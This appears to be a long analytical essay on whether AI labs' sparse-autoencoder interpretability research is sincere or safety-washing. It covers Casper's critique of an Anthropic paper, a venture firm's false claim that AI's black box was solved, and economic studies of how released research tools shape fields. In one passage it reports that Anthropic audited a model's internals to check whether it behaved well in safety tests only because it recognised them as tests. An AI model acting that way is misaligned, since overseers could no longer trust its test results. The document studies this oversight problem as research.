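The selling point for customers is reliability. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argues that testing AI from the outside isn't enough once businesses give it critical jobs. Ho has a commercial interest in this view, and his argument doesn't show that customers share it. Delaney and colleagues expected few customers to notice interpretability research.

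A company might also tell regulators that binding rules are less necessary because it can inspect its own models. But a regulator may then require it to inspect them before every release. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation might do better to say that inspection is impossible.

Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* makes the opposite complaint, that the AI industry builds myths around the "black box" and makes statistical machinery sound like a mysterious mind. So critics accuse companies of exaggerating both how mysterious their models are and how well the companies can now see inside them. Either exaggeration could help a company, so the tone of its publicity reveals little about its motives. Comparing particular claims with particular results, as one critic did in May 2024, is more useful.

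### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, made ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper came out on 21 May and reported SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Casper, who posts on LessWrong as scasper, responded the same day in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024). He judged that Anthropic had done the first three things on his list and none of the other seven. The wording and probabilities of the predictions are on the play-money betting site Manifold, on the page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

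| What the paper would do | Probability | Done? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the texts that activate a latent have something in common | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Turn hand-picked latents up or down and watch the effect | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE, and beat the usual cheap methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
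| Show that a model running through its SAE loses abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Find and remove a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Find and fix a new fault that the training data did not contain | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detect unusual inputs by the SAE's reconstruction error | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Make a model more robust by training it while disturbing its latents | 10% | No | −0.10 |
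| Make edits that nobody had picked for being easy | 5% | No | −0.05 |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did, where p was his probability, and −p points for each thing it did not do, so less likely successes scored higher. If his probabilities were right, each item would contribute p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0 points on average. Anthropic did 3 of the things, and he had expected 3.74, the sum of his probabilities, so the total score was 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

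That is a small shortfall. If the ten outcomes were independent, a score one point above or below zero would be ordinary, and there was about a one-in-three chance that none of the seven unlikely ones would happen. Success at one of those seven would probably have made the others more likely, which increases the chance of getting none. The outcomes that happened were exactly those Casper thought more likely than not, which is the single most likely result under his probabilities. The score also depends on how a team divides its work into papers, since a team that had removed a harmful behaviour might have saved that for a separate paper.

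His written objections matter more than the score. The first three items on his list had appeared in earlier interpretability research. Most of the other seven would have required SAEs to perform a practical task at least as well as some existing method.

### What Casper objected to

Casper called the experiments brilliant and useful for science, but he thought Anthropic had mostly shown off examples it had chosen because they worked. In a reply to a commenter, he described a fairer experiment. Researchers would take a list of edits chosen in advance, such as one from a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, and try to make each edit with an SAE.

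He also complained that Anthropic hadn't compared SAEs with existing ways to change a model's behaviour, such as retraining it, adding a steering vector, editing its weights or choosing its training data more carefully. Another commenter, Zack Davis, asked whether Anthropic hadn't done a practical task by steering Claude. Casper answered that this was a proof of concept, but not evidence that SAEs were competitive. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard to design, since SAEs need a lot of computing power before anyone can make an edit.

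His remaining complaints were about presentation. Anthropic had written that SAEs "produce interpretable features for large models", a general statement that rested mainly on one large model. He said the paper omitted earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which part of a model only seems to represent a single concept. Peer reviewers often catch such problems, but Anthropic didn't submit its interpretability papers for peer review. The company and its staff promoted each new paper on social media, and Casper believed Anthropic had arranged for a New York Times article to appear on the same day as this paper. He had started to wonder whether practical safety or a wish to "score points in social media, news, and government" better explained the team's work.

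Several of these complaints are easy to confirm, but they don't show why Anthropic acted as it did. Researchers in many fields choose striking examples, skip comparisons and advertise their papers without any plan to influence governments. Casper himself raised safety-washing only as a possibility.

### The replies

Chris Leong thought the criticism too strong. He argued that before the paper, people could reasonably have expected SAEs to work either better or worse on a large model, and that it was important to find out. Independent researchers could run some of the experiments that Casper found missing, but not the scaling test. After rereading the post, Leong accepted that Anthropic could establish one thing at a time, and said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if the company made no significant progress within a year on checking how robust its method was.

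Leong was right about the scaling test, since only Anthropic had the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet. For the same reason, outsiders couldn't compare SAEs with other methods on that model. Anthropic could have made a first comparison with fairly little effort, using a steering vector for each of a few chosen behaviours.

Cody Rushing pointed out that Anthropic had been open about the limits of its work. The paper discussed Anthropic's inability to evaluate its own results. Chris Olah, a founder of the research programme, told the New York Times that many challenges remained, but he added in the same sentence that the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. Two months later, Anthropic published Olah's note "The Next Five Hurdles" in its informal updates for other researchers. Casper agreed that Olah and his colleagues did a good job of saying how much was left to do.

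Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, considered the paper useful but thought people had systematically overrated the team's work, and that the team could do something about it. This particularly worried him in a field that hopes to detect subtle and dangerous failures, where overconfidence in the tools could itself be harmful. He wanted researchers to spend more effort on simple versions of tools that people could use. If he is right, readers could end up with a false sense of security even if everyone at Anthropic acted in good faith.

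The Manifold question was whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten things by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Its creator presumed that they hadn't, invited objections, and settled the question as "no" in early June. This is weak support for Casper, because the answer would still have been "no" if four more successes had brought the total to seven.

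### The claim that someone had opened the black box

Casper also said that Anthropic's publicity seemed to have led to a policy memo that made AI safety advocates look silly by claiming that researchers had already solved mechanistic interpretability. Commenters identified the memo's source as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the President of the United States and a House of Lords committee inquiring into large language models that safety advocates often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (If Anyone Builds It), a page on the website of a book warning against superhuman AI, quotes the sentence in full. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, told the US Senate nearly the same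 thing on 6 December in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023).

The claim supported an argument about regulation. Casado wrote that open-source software is safe because thousands or even millions of people read the code and look for flaws, and that this makes overbearing regulation unnecessary. The comparison only works for open AI models if people can interpret the weights, because otherwise they can't find flaws by reading them. Andreessen Horowitz likewise warned the Lords in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* that overbearing rules could hand leadership in AI to China.

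The claim was false, and people on both sides soon said so. DeepMind's Neel Nanda said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Casado conceded the point when pressed. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement to the President, later said that he hadn't proofread it and that the claim was clearly incorrect. As far as If Anyone Builds It could tell, neither the firm nor the other signatories contacted either government to correct it. The Lords don't seem to have relied much on the claim. In their report, they still saw a need for mandatory tests of high-risk models, according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the British trade association techUK.

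People disagreed more about whether the labs deserved any blame. Rushing said the error was entirely Andreessen Horowitz's, since Anthropic had never claimed to have solved interpretability. Nanda agreed, and said the firm had lied to governments, not been misled by Anthropic's hype. Casper called these points "basically fair" but asked where the public had got the idea that interpretability was solved, or soon would be. He expected that sweeping statements like Anthropic's sentence about large models had contributed. Another commenter thought it was reasonable to ask researchers to word their claims so that hostile readers can't misuse them, though this takes effort and may not be worth it.

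The dates count against Casper's explanation. The sentence he quoted is from May 2024, at least five months after the claims to the two governments. Anthropic had published an SAE paper in October 2023, but it dealt with a one-layer model and was far from solving the problem for modern systems. The Lords' call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, so if Andreessen Horowitz met the deadline, its submission preceded even that paper. The submission may have been late, since *If Anyone Builds It* places it after the briefing to the President. In the published sentences, the firm names no lab, paper or method. General excitement about interpretability may have made the claim sound more plausible, but a firm with a strong interest in avoiding regulation might have made it anyway.

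People who had no part in interpretability research can evidently use it for their political aims. A lab can't prevent this entirely, but its researchers can object publicly when it happens, as Nanda did.

### How to tell washing from sincere research

A company that cared only about its image would avoid some of the things a sincere research team does, especially those that might embarrass it. Four such practices therefore seem useful as evidence of sincerity: publishing failures, comparing new methods with simpler ones, using the methods in the company's own safety decisions, and giving critics the means to check its work.

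Google DeepMind provides the best example of a lab publishing a failure. In a March 2025 post, its team reported negative results and turned away from SAE research. The post seems unlikely to have helped promote SAEs. But DeepMind doesn't sell SAEs, and admitting that a research method has disappointed is less damaging than admitting to a fault in Gemini. Individual researchers can also gain respect by being frank.

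Anthropic was also reasonably candid about the limitations of its work, but mostly to specialists. Its informal updates included an inconclusive test of attribution dictionary learning and Olah's list of hurdles, while newspaper readers mainly heard about success. This matters because safety-washing is aimed at people who won't read the technical notes. A fairer measure of candour would be whether the main limitations appear in the announcements the public sees, a standard that Olah's remark to the New York Times partly meets.

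Anthropic's May 2024 paper does little to compare its method with simpler ones. Aaron Scher, commenting on Casper's post, noticed only a brief comparison in the appendix and no use of standard benchmarks. Anthropic could, for example, have adjusted the latents for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and measured whether the model's score on a sycophancy test changed. The Gemma Scope paper measures fidelity and sparsity, which also don't show whether its SAEs beat simpler tools at a practical task. DeepMind's team later made such comparisons and published them, even though SAEs often did worse.

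Publishing a comparison with simpler methods is stronger evidence of a lab's sincerity than omitting one is of safety-washing. A scientist who wants to know how models represent concepts may not care whether SAEs make better classifiers than linear probes. The omission is more serious when the company tells the public that the work makes AI safer, because it then needs evidence that the work is useful.

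A lab's use of interpretability in its own decisions is harder to fake, since it takes up skilled staff shortly before a product launch and may uncover a problem. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic examined the model's internals, partly to find out whether it behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. This suggests that the company thinks its methods are useful for more than publicity, although publishing the audit is good publicity too. The evidence would be stronger if a company stated beforehand which findings would delay a release, and then acted on them. The audit also came more than a year after Casper's post, so it is better evidence of what the research became than of the motives for promoting it in 2024.

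The SAEs that labs have released can hardly pass this test, because they don't work on the labs' commercial models. Releasing them is evidence that a lab supports outside research, but not that it uses the same tools to decide whether its own products are safe.

Releases do much better at giving critics access. Anyone who doubts that SAEs work can download Gemma Scope and compare it with a linear probe or a steering vector on the same model. A company that mainly wanted admiration would be taking an unnecessary risk by making such tests so easy. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs allow similar comparisons, although a bad result on a model that old would hardly embarrass the company.

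Anthropic didn't release its Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, but it did publish an online tool for browsing examples of the texts that activated them. This was enough for Scher to find a possible weakness in the latent that Anthropic had labelled as the concept of an advanced AI threatening humanity. To serve as an alarm, such a latent should activate strongly on texts about dangerous AI and only weakly on loosely related texts. But at least one clearly relevant passage, about machines programmed to destroy all technology but their own, activated it only weakly. An alarm set to go off only above some higher level would have missed it. Scher acknowledged that he had picked the example by hand, and without the SAE itself he couldn't measure how often this happened.

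Casper's criticism didn't prevent him from working with the labs either. He co-authored the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues alongside lab staff.

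## How a release changes what outside researchers study

A lab can't make outside researchers use its tools, so a release influences the field only by changing which project looks best to researchers choosing one. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), by the sociologist Joan Fujimura, traces choices of this kind among American biologists, many of whom took up the same approach within a few years.

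### The oncogene bandwagon

Fujimura calls it a bandwagon when many people, laboratories and organisations put their resources into one approach to a problem. Her example was oncogene theory, which held that genes present in every normal cell can turn into genes that cause cancer. Biologists could test it with recombinant DNA technology, which comprised new techniques for cutting, copying and reading genes. Fujimura calls the theory and the techniques together a package. The theory gave biologists a reason to study a particular gene and a way to interpret the result, and the techniques gave them the steps in between. At the end of 1983 one researcher described the work to her as a fixed series of steps in which they found the protein involved, cloned its gene and then sequenced the gene.

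The package of theory and techniques spread once the techniques had become routine. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for DNA sequencing, asked a student with no sequencing experience to sequence a bacterial gene, and the student read about 1,000 bases in seven months. By 1982 laboratories could buy a manual of procedures. Supporters of the theory also gave away their probes, pieces of DNA that find a particular gene. One group received so many requests that a technician spent all day making and posting probes, until the group gave its stocks to a non-profit supplier.

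The US National Institutes of Health began counting oncogene projects as a separate category in 1983, when it funded 54 of them with $5.5 million. In 1987 it funded 648, with $103.2 million. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since applicants had a reason to mention oncogenes once money was available. Fujimura judged that by 1984 people were taking up oncogene research mainly because so many others had.

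Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also tend to pass on the theory behind them, superposition. For instance, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) introduces its method by describing neurons that respond to unrelated things, then superposition, then SAEs, and finally the set of SAEs that Google has released for download.

Fujimura studied a single case, in which a bandwagon had already formed, so her account can't show how often a good package of theory and method fails to attract researchers. She leaves open whether such packages matter as much in other bandwagons. The biologists she studied also had other reasons to change topics. Many tumour virologists took up oncogene research after a critical review of their government programme and cuts to its funding.

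### From a download to a habit

A release most directly affects outside research by making a study easier to start. According to the instructions for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to Gemma Scope, a user installs a free library and loads an SAE with one short command. Releasing only code can leave researchers with far more to do. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier interpretability study with access to the original code, but the code was scattered over several versions, and many scripts needed substantial changes before they worked.

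How much work a release saves depends on the research question. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology requests, used Gemma Scope for its main results on Gemma 2. Google had not released SAEs for the newer Gemma 4, so the team trained one itself. It had also trained a small SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 on a laptop graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. Outsiders can therefore make an SAE for a narrow purpose with modest hardware. But a project that follows a computation through all 26 layers of the same Gemma 2 model might not happen without a release.

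Tutorials and demos affect which method newcomers encounter first. Lieberum and colleagues present their Neuronpedia demo as an introduction to AI interpretability and to the inner workings of Gemma 2 2B. Someone who starts there could easily think that interpretability consists only of studying SAEs. The Gemma Scope paper also lists 25 open problems chosen by Neel Nanda, many with references to earlier work. Leading oncogene researchers similarly suggested problems for others to study. J. Michael Bishop's 1983 review connected oncogenes to evolution, normal growth and inherited disease, and proposed experiments that other laboratories could do with skills they had or could easily acquire. Fujimura calls such problems "doable". One senior scientist told her that young researchers needed quick data for their grant applications, so they avoided fundamental problems and worked on a small piece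 of whatever was popular.

If everyone plots SAEs by sparsity and fidelity, researchers can publish small improvements that others will recognise as results. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU, their own team's design, because it slightly improved this trade-off, although human raters found its latents about as easy to interpret as those of two rival designs. Released SAEs also give researchers a baseline to beat. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes Gemma Scope in its comparisons, alongside SAEs that the team trained on about 50 million words and word fragments. Each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on at least 4 billion. Few outside researchers could have produced a baseline on that scale for one paper.

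A method is a safer choice for a student when supervisors and reviewers already know it. A graduate student told Fujimura that he moved from immunology to oncogenes after his professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." Standard equipment also gave results authority. Fujimura reports that very few biologists would have challenged a result from a mass spectrometer. Reviewers at machine learning conferences may likewise ask fewer basic questions about a familiar method, or they may be tired of seeing it, and we can't tell which from interviews with biologists.

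The same student thought that if the work turned out to be unimportant, "you can always change later." Fujimura is less optimistic, because changing direction requires new skills, staff and equipment, and acquiring them takes time away from experiments. Interpretability researchers can probably change direction more easily because they work with software. Someone who has learned to extract activations for an SAE can use them to train a linear probe the same afternoon. They would still lose their knowledge of particular latents, their half-finished papers and some of their standing as experts.

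### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose 100 researchers choose between approaches A and B, and each picks the one with the higher score:

score = value − set-up cost + 0.05 × number of colleagues using it

The last term represents the help, comparable results and informed reviewers that researchers get when others make the same choice. All the numbers are invented. A is worth 10 and B is worth 12, starting either one subtracts 6, and the researchers are split evenly at first. For simplicity, each researcher counts as one of their own colleagues.

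| Situation | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, before any release | 10 − 6 + 2.5 = 6.5 | 12 − 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 |
| Even split, after a release cuts A's cost to 1 | 10 − 1 + 2.5 = 11.5 | 8.5 |
| Everyone on A | 10 − 1 + 5 = 14 | about 6 for one person who leaves |
| Everyone on A, after tests cut its value to 6 | 6 − 1 + 5 = 10 | about 6 for one person who leaves |
| Everyone on B, after the same tests | about 5 for one person who leaves | 12 − 6 + 5 = 11 |

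Without the release, researchers would gradually move to approach B. The release makes approach A three points better, so they move to A, and each move makes A more attractive to the rest. Their choice is reasonable because everyone now scores 14, compared with 11 if they had all moved to B. Apart from the release, A is the slightly worse approach, but the release benefits each researcher more than they lose by using A.

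In this model, leaving an approach is harder than taking it up. Once tests show that A is worth only 6, everyone would gain a point if they all switched to B, but anyone who switches alone drops from 10 to about 6. Staying with A remains the better choice until 40 people have left. Joining A required no coordination, since each person gained by moving immediately.

The formula doesn't include the lab's intentions. If a team had trained SAEs for its own use and put them online as an afterthought, the resources needed for A would have fallen by the same amount, and the same people would have switched to it.

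Even without the colleague term, the release would draw people to A, which would score 9 to B's 6. After the tests, B would lead by 6 to 5, and people would leave A one by one. With these numbers, people become trapped in A once each colleague adds a little more than 0.01 to a person's score. A second release that cuts B's cost to 1 as well can free them. The first person to leave would then score about 11 instead of 10, and others would have reason to follow until everyone scored 16.

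The result that A's existing users would gain by moving to B together is more fragile. It depends on subtracting 1 for setting up A every time people choose, as if every project needed some fresh preparation. If existing users never have to set A up again, staying on A is worth 11 to them, the same as moving together to B. They would then have no reason to organise a move, although newcomers would still be better off in a field that used B.

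### What the model leaves out

Real researchers disagree about what an approach is worth. When everyone else works on A and scores 14, a researcher who values B at more than 20 will work on B alone. After the tests, anyone who values B at more than about 16 will leave A for B, and each departure makes leaving a little easier for the next person. So a few researchers who value B highly can start a move away from A that nobody would begin in the model.

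The model also has a fixed group of a hundred people, but interpretability has grown very quickly. Newcomers have no SAE skills to lose, and a group of them in a training programme could start on B together. But newcomers also depend most on tutorials and mentors, so a growing field might concentrate on one method faster.

Some researchers benefit from choosing a method that few others use. The first good paper on a neglected method may attract more attention than the hundredth on a popular one, and the popular method has fewer easy questions left. If these advantages outweigh the benefits of working on the same method as others, each researcher who adopts a method makes it less attractive to the next, and researchers spread across different methods without anyone directing them to.

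Finally, researchers don't know the values 10 and 12 and have to guess them. When a respected team uses a lot of computing power on SAEs, an outsider may reasonably infer that SAEs are promising. A release can therefore raise people's estimate of A's value as well as reduce the work A requires. If the same team publicly changes its mind, that estimate can fall.

### Which model, which layer and which measure

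Even researchers who would have chosen SAEs anyway must decide which model to study, and trained SAEs exist for only a few. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) reports experiments on Gemma 2 2B, more than two years after Gemma Scope came out. An old, small model can be a sensible choice for testing a training method, since earlier results are available for comparison, but it is less suitable for finding out how current models behave.

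The experiments use layer 12 of that model's 26. Gemma Scope includes SAEs for every layer, but most layers have only two sizes. Layer 12 has seven, from about 16,000 latents to about a million, because Lieberum and colleagues wanted to help people study how latents split as SAEs grow. Researchers might have picked a middle layer anyway, so the use of layer 12 is weak evidence that the release determined their choice. The release does make other layers less convenient for studies that compare SAE sizes.

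The limits of a release also constrain researchers who criticize it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether the descriptions attached to latents hold up when the same content appears in other languages, scripts and wordings. The team used released models, SAEs and descriptions because they wanted to audit what people actually use. For their main model, Gemma 3 27B, they examined every layer with SAEs of 16,384 latents, of which roughly 10 to 20 were active at a time.

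Google generally recommends larger SAEs with 30 to 60 active latents. But for the sets that cover every layer, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists only two sizes and two sparsity levels, with targets of about 10 and about 100 active latents. Anyone who wanted all the layers had to give up the recommended sparsity or train new SAEs. The audit's team varied both size and sparsity and found that its main result held. It also repeated the main analyses on Llama 3.1 8B, using another group's released SAEs. Repeating analyses this way is good practice, but it is only possible where somebody has released a second set.

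A release can also settle what counts as progress. Gemma Scope came with published scores for sparsity and fidelity, which researchers could try to beat with later designs. A method that made latents more useful for catching harmful requests, but reconstructed activations less well, would look worse by those scores. Researchers can use other measures, but they have to persuade readers that a new measure matters before they can claim an improvement. The Gemma Scope team never presented its scores as definitive, and McDougall and colleagues repeated a year later that researchers had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

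### Intended and unintended agenda-setting

Some of this influence is deliberate. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) points out that available tools and models can shape researchers' priorities, so a company can use a release to encourage work on topics it cares about. Its example is OPT, a set of open language models from Meta, whose makers hoped that outside researchers would help with problems such as bias and toxic language. The paper also suggests that a popular open model can become a standard before any competing one develops, which may happen whether or not its maker planned it.

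DeepMind openly uses its lists of open problems to set an agenda for outside researchers. McDougall and colleagues explain that their 2025 list reflects changes in the team's own views, and say they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". The 2024 list had three problems under a heading for improvements to SAEs. The 2025 list drops that heading and has seven problems about practical applications and model behaviour, up from four. In both lists, DeepMind also invites researchers to challenge the method, and in the later one it asks for tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.

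Outside researchers can ignore the problems that a lab lists. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training changes a model's internals, a question on both of DeepMind's lists. But the question was already familiar when Nanda listed it, and he cited an earlier paper about it, so the list may not have prompted this study. To show that the list had an effect, one would have to find that work on the listed problems grew faster than work on comparable problems he left out.

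The unintended influence is harder for researchers to ignore, because it changes how much work each kind of study takes. The team probably didn't mean to discourage work on other companies' models when it chose Gemma, or on other layers when it released more SAE sizes for one layer. Intended and unintended influence can even conflict. In 2025 the team advised against one kind of SAE research and, with the same release, made SAEs easier to use on five more models.

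Outside researchers also influence labs. McDougall and colleagues present Gemma Scope 2 as a response to a surge of research using SAEs, so outside demand helped prompt the release, which then made such research easier. Comparing the number of SAE papers before and after the release would mix the two effects.

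## What released tools did to research in other fields

To measure the effect of a release, researchers have to separate it from demand that would have grown anyway. Economists have done this in a few cases where a research tool suddenly became available for reasons largely unrelated to what scientists wanted to study. In the two best-documented cases, genetically engineered mice and a camera for a games console, research became more varied. In machine learning, by contrast, much of the work with shared datasets uses only a small number of them.

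### Mice that academics could suddenly use

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice for medical research. Cre-lox technology turns off a gene in one chosen tissue, and Onco technology inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer or another disease. Academics who wanted such a mouse were supposed to sign a licence that required yearly reports to DuPont, limited sharing with colleagues, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any resulting commercial product. Very few universities signed. Making a new mouse took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents.

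The US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to give academics free and simple access to Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and to Onco mice a year later. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, could then distribute Cre-lox mice to everyone. It had already been distributing Onco mice in defiance of DuPont.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) treated these agreements as a natural experiment. Researchers who use a new mouse usually cite the article that described it, so the study compared citations to 130 articles about DuPont-controlled mice with citations to 2,041 articles about other mice. Most of the others were "knock-out" mice, made by deleting a gene. The University of Utah had patented that technique but never enforced the patent, so access to knock-out mice didn't change.

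The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the affected group's change over the same period. This relies on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

| Citations to the DuPont mice | Change relative to the other mice |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| By senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
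| By senior authors who had | +13% (not statistically significant) |
| Keywords new to research on that mouse | +26% |
| Keywords already linked to that mouse | −7.5% (not statistically significant) |
| Journals new to research on that mouse | +38% |
| Journals that had already published such research | +20% |

The agreements brought in new people and new questions more than they increased the existing kind of work. The effect also grew over time, with citations 22% higher in the first three years after a two-year window for papers to appear, and 43% higher after that. Murray and colleagues found no sign that citations for the DuPont mice had been rising relative to the others before the agreements, although there were too few DuPont mice for precise yearly estimates. In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) add that easier access did not reduce the creation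 of new mice.

The effect also depended on which restriction DuPont lifted. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and after the agreement citations in basic-science journals rose by 120%, with no change in applied journals. Researchers could already get Onco mice informally, so the Onco agreement mainly removed DuPont's claim on later products. Citations in applied journals then rose by 57%, with no significant change in basic-science journals. The owner of a tool can therefore influence the direction of research by changing only the terms of access. The Cre-lox figures come from just 28 articles, so the exact size of that increase is uncertain.

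Some of the new work may have replaced other work. Judging by the average citation rates in the 2009 paper, the DuPont mice together received roughly 1,700 citations a year and the comparison mice about 41,000. A 30% rise for the DuPont mice is about 500 citations a year. If all of these came from researchers who would otherwise have used the comparison mice, that group would have lost only about 1% of its citations, too little to notice. The study shows that access led to the rise, but not how much came from redirecting researchers and how much from adding to their work.

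### A games controller that became a research instrument

Microsoft launched the Kinect on 4 November 2010 as a $150 add-on for its Xbox games console. The device recorded movement in three dimensions. Computer scientists had previously written their own complicated software to work out depth from ordinary cameras, or paid $10,000 to $20,000 for a low-resolution depth camera.

Microsoft did not intend the Kinect for research, so any effect the device had on research topics was unplanned. When an electronics company offered $1,000 for software that would connect a Kinect to other devices, Microsoft said it would work with law enforcement to prevent tampering. The electronics company doubled the prize, and a Spanish student won it a week after the Kinect's launch. Microsoft dropped its objections within another ten days.

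In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) studied the effect of Microsoft's Kinect on computer scientists and electrical engineers, using papers from the four years before its launch and the four years after. Their sample included 12,549 people who had published on motion sensing before the launch and 9,590 who did so only afterward. They compared each group with researchers whose output, number of co-authors and breadth of topics had been similar before the launch.

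Researchers already in the area went from publishing 1.18 papers a year to 1.25, while their comparison group fell from 1.21 to 1.15. This is a relative gain of roughly 11%, or 9% after adjusting for career stage and other differences. The number of topics these researchers covered also rose by 8% relative to the comparison group, based on software that sorted the papers' abstracts into about 50 topics a year.

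The increases were much larger for newcomers, who published 65% more papers and covered 65% more topics. Even without their papers on motion sensing, both increases were 36%. One newcomer had worked on sound waves. After the Kinect appeared, he began combining sound and video to detect seizures in infants.

The 65% estimate is probably too high, because Furman and Teodoridis identified the newcomers by what they published after the launch. Someone who published many papers in those years was more likely to have at least one about motion sensing, so this group would have looked unusually productive even if the Kinect had changed nothing. Matching people on their earlier work can't remove that bias. The 8% estimate is more trustworthy because those researchers had joined the field before the Kinect existed.

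The measure behind the 8% increase adds up the topics of all the researchers' papers, so it rises when they write more papers. Their output grew by about as much (9%), so even this increase doesn't mean that they spread a fixed amount of work over more subjects. The number of different topics they covered rose by 5%. The Kinect seems to have saved them time, which they used to write more papers, some on new subjects.

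### Broader researchers in a narrower field

Both studies measure variety around one researcher or one mouse, whereas the complaint about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is about variety across the whole field, which can fall even as each researcher's work becomes more varied. Suppose ten researchers each work on a different topic, and a newly released tool leads them all to spend half their time on the same additional topic. Each researcher now covers two topics, but half of the field's work is on a single topic, when previously no topic had more than a tenth.

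Furman and Teodoridis also found that about 1% of authors who first appeared in the database in 2010 started with a paper on motion sensing, compared with about 2.5% in 2014. There is no comparison group for these newcomers, so the Kinect may not explain the whole increase. The database gains well over 100,000 authors a year, so a very popular instrument can attract thousands of them without noticeably narrowing the field. In a field of a few hundred people, however, a tool that attracts fifty is already used by a large share of them.

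### Datasets that everyone uses

Machine learning researchers often compare methods by scoring them on a shared dataset, called a benchmark. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) counts how many papers used each benchmark dataset. Among datasets with first recorded results in 2018, the most popular 22% in language processing were used by as many papers as all the others combined, and the figure for computer vision was 21%. For datasets from all years, the figures were 10% in language processing and 5% in computer vision.

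The average vision dataset in that top 5% had about 19 times as many papers as the average dataset outside it. Some of this gap exists because older datasets have had longer to collect users. In the 2018 group, which gives a fairer comparison, the popular datasets had between three and four times as many papers as the rest.

*DataFinder* (2023), a study of how to recommend datasets to researchers, found that in every field, more than half of the papers using public datasets used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of recordings made from a moving car. The study identified datasets with automatic rules that were designed to avoid false matches but missed some real ones. If the rules missed obscure datasets more often than famous ones, these figures are too high.

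Learning analytics, which uses data to study how people learn, is a smaller field. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers from it and two neighbouring fields. The papers used 172 datasets, of which 116 had already been published elsewhere. Four of the 20 most popular came from a single tutoring system, ASSISTments. Two winners of a dataset prize were used six times each, and another only once. Evidently, a release can be free, public and recommended by experts but have almost no effect on what people study. Research on famous releases such as the Kinect can't show how often this happens.

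None of the dataset studies has a comparison group, so they can't show what researchers would have used if the popular datasets had not existed. Some datasets may be popular because they are better. Concentration is also part of what makes a benchmark useful, because teams that each test their own method on a different dataset can't tell which method is best.

### What the widening and narrowing cases had in common

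| Tool | What users choose for themselves | Benefit of using the same one as others | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont mice | The question, and often the disease | Earlier results on the same mouse | Knock-out mice, already freely available |
| Kinect | What to record and why | Shared software | Other depth cameras, at a much higher price |
| Benchmark datasets | The method to test | Scores that readers can compare | Many datasets, but few that everyone recognises |

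Researchers benefit from using a general instrument on something new. An archaeologist and a construction engineer could both use a Kinect without caring what the other did with it. With a benchmark, researchers benefit from keeping the data the same, because nobody is persuaded by a score on an unfamiliar dataset. In the previous section's model of researcher choice, the bonus a researcher gets for each colleague who makes the same choice would be small for the Kinect and large for a benchmark.

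This explanation is plausible, but the cases also differ in field, decade and method of measurement. The studies of mice and the Kinect measured how varied the work around each mouse or person became, while the dataset studies measured how unevenly researchers used the available datasets. Mouse research was also very uneven in how much it was used. The mouse articles in the sample averaged 211 citations, and the most cited had 2,543. Part of the contrast may come from what the economists chose to measure.

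The number of suppliers probably matters too. Before the agreements, biologists could choose from nearly 1,900 knock-out mice in the sample, and more than a hundred mice from many different laboratories then became easier to get. No single supplier's preferences determined what all biologists could study, whereas a released set of SAEs reflects the choices of one team. This is an inference from how the cases differ, because none of these studies tests the effect of having one supplier instead of several.

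SAEs combine features of an instrument and a benchmark. Gemma Scope resembles a collection of lab mice, because researchers can use the same fixed objects to study many different questions. It is less general than a Kinect, because researchers can't use it on a different model. It also serves as a benchmark when researchers compare new designs against its sparsity and fidelity scores. Such a release would probably bring in new people and new applications, while drawing their work towards one method and one family of models.

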